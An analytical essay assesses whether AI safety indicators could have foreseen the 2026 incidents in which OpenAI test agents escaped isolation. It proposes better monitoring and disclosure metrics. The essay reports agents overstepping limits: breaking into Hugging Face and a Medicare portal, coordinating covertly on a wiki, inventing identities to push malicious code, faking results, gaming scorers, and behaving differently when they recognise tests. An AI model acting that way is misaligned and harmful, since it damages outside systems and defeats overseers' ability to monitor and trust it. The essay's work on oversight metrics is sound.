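A good monitoring system reveals weaknesses before they cause damage. The incidents of summer 2026 are a test of the existing systems, all of which had covered OpenAI in some way before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, looked for the answers to their test, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI ran the test without most of the safeguards it uses on its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

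In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents crashed an internal service, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

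Other developers had similar failures. Besides Anthropic's four cases, Infosecurity Magazine mentions a testing incident at Meta in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Some failures happened at contractors. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this in August. ITPro also links misconfigurations at Irregular to incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

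In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, faking results or covering their tracks.

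### Whether any indicator gave a warning

| System | Closest indicator | What it showed about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' rubric | Red-teaming for a list of dangers | Credit for covering the whole list |
| OpenAI's safety framework | A statement that models run in isolation | A control that existed, with no figures on how well it worked |
| Hiroshima report | How the company tests a model before release | Many testers, countries and languages; nothing on the security of the tests |
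| AI Safety Index | Six indicators on risk assessment | First place in that domain |

None of the four would have led a reader to expect the break-in. The statement in the second row, from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning outgoing connections are limited. That was true of the test in July, but the agents got around the limits. The tick boxes in the new Hiroshima questionnaire wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI could honestly have ticked the one for network isolation.

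OpenAI's capability thresholds were no better as a warning, since a threshold that is hard to apply after a break-in is unlikely to predict one. After the incident, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had met the framework's "Critical" standard for cyber attacks. One expert thought that they had, on "a plain reading", but the article notes that the wording is open to dispute.

The AI Safety Index came closest. The Future of Life Institute asked companies three survey questions about internal deployment and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of such deployment earlier. It ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. Both reasons may have been sound, but no indicator covered how safely OpenAI ran its tests. The tests were themselves a source of danger, since the break-in happened during a test of dangerous capabilities.

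METR's report did contain a warning two months before the break-in. METR had seen internal models and non-public information, whereas the four systems in the table depend mostly on what companies choose to write about themselves.

### Models used or tested only inside the company

Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and the Index's risk-assessment domain also covers current flagships. The research model behind most of the break-in was neither a flagship nor a product, so neither assessment would have covered it.

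Tests of the public product would also have revealed little about this model. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise its surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A favourable result for ChatGPT could therefore be accurate and still reveal almost nothing about how the same model behaves inside the laboratory.

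An indicator could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many of its large training runs and most of the work its agents did for its programmers, but not during the test in which agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

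A suitable metric is the share of internal agent runs that a company monitors live, with a separate figure for tests in which it has reduced the safeguards. The separate figure matters because dangerous tests may be a tiny part of the total. If a company monitors 990 of 1,000 runs and the other ten are its riskiest tests, the overall share is 99%, but the share for risky tests could be zero.

Outside investigators can examine internal models after an incident, but only within the scope the developer allows. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the text notes. That is reassuring about that week, but the late-May sightings and the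 June alert fell outside it, so readers must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nothing came of them.

### Procedures that existed and outcomes that nobody published

In June 2026, OpenAI could have answered yes if asked whether it isolates its tests, monitors for suspicious activity, and has staff respond to alerts at any hour. Its framework describes how the company triages and investigates incidents, but gives no figures for how often it does so or how long it takes.

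The time from the first alert to the end of the dangerous activity would be more informative. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. This single number is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its response on 5 July interrupted the activity for a few days, but it reflects what went wrong much better than recording that the company has an alert system. Counted from the late-May sightings, the delay was more than seven weeks. The indicator therefore has to define a warning, and the definition should include reports from any employee. Otherwise, a company could improve its figure by classifying awkward reports as research observations.

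OpenAI has since set itself a rule that could become a metric. When staff are paged about one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could publish the share of these alerts for which staff met that limit, and an assessor could check that figure against the logs or set off some alerts as a drill.

The training data contained an even earlier warning. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more frequent as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A monthly rate of such attempts per thousand runs might have alarmed somebody before there was a victim. This rate is the best candidate for an indicator that would have worked beforehand, though OpenAI improved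 its monitors with hindsight, and the version it had in May might have missed part of the rise.

### Late disclosure: the Australian Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for medical spending figures as part of an internal test got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent saw non-public material such as aggregate statistics and file names, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal records.

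The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That is a delay of 84 days. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put the access in the early hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. With both dates in Australian time, the delay is 83 days. One day hardly matters here, but it would for a 72-hour deadline, so the metric needs a fixed time zone.

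OpenAI didn't know about the access for much of that time. It found the case in August while reviewing old test and training runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The table splits the delay at that point and compares it with the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers that its agents did it | 20 July | Between 1 and 12 August |
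| OpenAI notifies the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Event to discovery | 9 days | 43 to 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 1 day at most | 29 to 40 days |
| Event to notice | 10 days at most | 83 days |

Time from event to notice measures how long the victim was exposed without being told. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the breach, so it needed a warning from OpenAI. Time from discovery to notice measures how long the company took to warn the victim once it knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face almost at once but took at least four weeks to tell Australia, so slow detection explains only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable,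 but a company can send a short preliminary warning while it checks.

Two companies that take the same total time to notify victims of an incident can need different remedies. Suppose company A finds an incident after two days and tells the victim 28 days later, while company B takes 28 days to find one and two more to tell the victim. Both have a delay of 30 days, but A has to change its notification rules and B has to improve its monitoring.

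Measuring delay only from discovery or only from the event also creates a bad incentive. Legal deadlines usually start at discovery. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to such things as health or property, counted from when they become aware of it. A company that rarely searches its logs will therefore rarely face a deadline. Counting from the event, however, penalises a company that reviews old runs. If OpenAI hadn't carried out its August review, it might have had no Medicare delay to report. Companies should publish the dates of both the event and its discovery for every incident, and say how they discovered it.

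Monitors also need to define when the delay ends. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. It would be wrong to attribute all nine days to OpenAI, but a company shouldn't be able to end the measured delay by writing to any address it can find. Monitors could treat the delay as over when the company sends notice to a designated contact, and record separately when somebody acknowledges it.

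Recent incident counts will also be too low. An incident from November that a company discovers in February can't appear in a December report, so that report includes only the November incidents the company found quickly. Companies should group incidents by the month they happened and update the counts for earlier months as they find more.

An indicator that tracks whether companies meet reporting deadlines misses incidents that have no deadline. Agents from OpenAI wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which they used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after outsiders had published it, and Fortune (2026) reports that its statement didn't say when it had learned of the episode. The company regarded the episode as misalignment and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. That argument has some merit, because the episode doesn't fit the EU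 code's categories well either. But a company could then leave such incidents out and still report that it met every deadline. The indicator should cover any unauthorised action on somebody else's system, whether or not it did measurable harm.

### Developers and testers outside the schemes

METR's 44 incidents come from work with four of the nine companies that the AI Safety Index covers. METR had no internal access to the other five, so the absence of DeepSeek or xAI from its list is not evidence of how their agents behave.

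The Index does grade companies that have promised very little, but on less evidence. The institute says its ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation, because neither company has published a safety framework. Outsiders can test the models whose weights these companies release, but they can't learn that way what happens while the companies are training and testing them.

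Every scheme should publish its results alongside the share of known frontier developers that supplied the information. If only four of nine companies reported, "no serious incidents at the four companies that reported, out of nine" is more honest than "no serious incidents", which is a much stronger claim.

The schemes also mostly leave out testers, including government ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running security tests with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity, but AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test. It identified the incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A developer that promises to test safely should include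 the tests it commissions from others in its reporting, for example by giving the share that have live monitoring and an agreed deadline for reporting incidents.

### Models that behave differently when they detect a test

Nearly all the indicators in use rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't, and that it recognises four tests out of five. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%, while the rate in real work is 2%, about four times as high.

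The incidents don't prove that this is happening, but they make it hard to rule out. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the test would score them, and they continued attacking Hugging Face partly because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found the answer. AISI can't yet tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test, which seems to be why the model in Irregular's test attacked a real website.

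One possible indicator is the difference between how often a model breaks the rules on obvious tests and how often it does so on the same tasks disguised as ordinary work. A large difference means that the other test results deserve little trust. A small difference is weaker evidence that they can be trusted, because the model may have recognised the disguised tasks as tests. Assessors could also record how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

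### Why a raw incident count misleads

Suppose a company detected and reported 20% of its 100 incidents last year and 60% of its 50 incidents this year. Its reported count would rise from 20 to 30 even though the actual number of incidents had halved.

OpenAI's published total grew during the investigation. Its first statement, on 21 July, named one victim. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added four accounts on four other services. In September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further sites, including a chemistry wiki run by a schoolteacher, that independent researchers had linked to agents seemingly built by OpenAI. Much of this activity predated the first statement. The 80-odd cases in California's suit likewise reflect how hard OpenAI searched as well as how its agents behaved.

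Incident totals depend on the unit of counting as much as on the search. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and treats them all as one incident, so 19, 10 and 1 are all correct counts. A single fault at a contractor such as Irregular can also appear on several developers' lists, so adding up those lists would count it more than once.

#### Rates

Dividing incidents by the number of runs helps compare companies or models that have been tested different amounts. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

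But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The difference between the models is therefore less certain than the calculation suggests. AISI warns that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions. A rate also doesn't correct for poor detection, since a company that misses most incidents will have a low rate as well as a low count.

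#### Severity classes

The OECD's incident monitor builds its entries from news articles and uses AI to label them. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), concerns actual damage to users. Another, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), concerns a reorganisation in which no AI system failed. The monitor includes the reorganisation because it might make future incidents more likely. Both are reasonable to track, but a total that combines them has no clear meaning.

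A scheme could instead count incidents separately by severity, as in this illustrative scale:

| Class | What the agent did | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke a rule inside the company's own systems | Messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart |
| 2 | Acted on an outside system without getting private data or control | Posts on the German wiki |
| 3 | Got non-public data from an outside system, or control of it | Medicare portal; Hugging Face |
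| 4 | Caused deaths, injuries or major disruption | None of the incidents described here |

Even these classes are coarse, since they group the Medicare case with the Hugging Face case, where the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers. A scale that starts too high is worse. An indicator that counted only what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths, would have stayed at zero all summer.

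Incident classes based on results also give too little weight to near misses. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert human. A scheme should record both what happened and what could plausibly have happened if the attempt had succeeded. The second judgement is more subjective, so somebody other than the company should make it.

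#### Independent discovery

The share of known incidents that someone outside the company found first suggests how much the company misses. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own servers, and AISI and Irregular found the failures in their tests. OpenAI found the Medicare case. Outside researchers first published the wiki episode, but Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had already known for weeks, so the indicator has to distinguish finding an incident from disclosing it.

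The share found by outsiders helps to explain changes in a company's count. If the count rises from 20 to 30 while the outsiders' share falls from 60% to 20%, better detection is a likely reason. If the count falls while the outsiders' share rises, the company may simply be looking less carefully. But the share also depends on how hard outsiders look, and they can find only what leaves traces visible to them. They had little chance of finding the Medicare breach, which neither Australia's own systems nor any outside researcher had noticed before OpenAI's email.
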